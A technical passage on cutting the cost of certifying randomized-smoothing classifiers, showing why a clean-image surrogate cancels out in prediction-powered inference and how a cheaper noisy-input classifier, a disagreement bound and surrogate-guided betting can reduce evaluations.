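Prediction-powered inference combines many easily computed predictions with a few real measurements. It averages the predictions over a large sample, then adds the average of measurement minus prediction over a small sample. The result is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, and good predictions make it more precise. Using a surrogate's predictions this way seems natural.

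At a single input, this does not work with a surrogate that sees only the clean image. Let Yᵢ be 1 if f returns class A on the i-th noisy copy and 0 otherwise. The surrogate's prediction for every noisy copy of x is the same number, q_A. The combined estimate from n evaluations is

q_A + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − q_A) = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ,

which is the ordinary hit frequency. The prediction cancels out, and the variance is still p_A(1 − p_A)/n. To reduce the variance, a prediction would have to indicate which noisy copies f will classify differently, and a constant cannot do this.

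The surrogate can help estimate averages over many images, such as the mean top-class probability of a test set, because its predictions differ between images and can explain some of the variation. But a precise average does not certify any particular image.

A faster classifier h that runs on the noisy copies themselves can reduce the variance at a single input. Suppose f hits with probability 0.7 and h disagrees with f on 1% of the copies. The variance of a single hit is 0.21, while the variance of the difference between f's and h's hits is at most 0.01. If we can run h as often as we like, we need about 21 times fewer evaluations of f for the same precision.

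A certificate also needs a valid lower bound, and Clopper-Pearson does not apply directly to the differences, which can be −1, 0 or 1. The disagreement method avoids this problem. Ugare and colleagues mention that the original network can be the quantised one and the modified network the full-precision one, so h can take the place of the network with the large sample. We bound from below the probability that h returns A, and from above the probability that h returns A while f does not. Subtracting the second bound from the first gives a valid lower bound on the probability that f returns A, because the disagreements we leave out, in which f returns A and h does not, can only raise that probability. The failure levels of the two bounds add up as before.

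This also works for new images if we run both networks on them. With the numbers from the earlier example, h runs on 100,000 noisy copies and f on 10,000 of them, and they have 10 harmful disagreements. If h takes a tenth as much compute per copy as f, the total equals 20,000 evaluations of f, compared with about 37,000 for the same radius without h. If h takes a third as much, the total is about 43,000, which is more than without h. The method also takes more compute when nearly all evaluations agree, because f alone then needs few of them.

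The surrogate's prediction can still save some evaluations if it is used to set the gambler's bets. Ville's inequality holds for any bets that the gambler fixes before seeing the next outcome, so q̂ may start from the surrogate's prediction. If the surrogate predicts 0.99 and every evaluation is a hit, the lower bound exceeds 1/2 after 11 evaluations instead of 13. To guard against a bad prediction, the gambler can put half of the initial wealth on the surrogate's bets and half on Voráček's, and the test in this example still takes 11 evaluations. If the surrogate is badly wrong, the half on Voráček's bets has to grow by a factor of 2,000 instead of 1,000. This takes a few more evaluations, but the bound remains valid.
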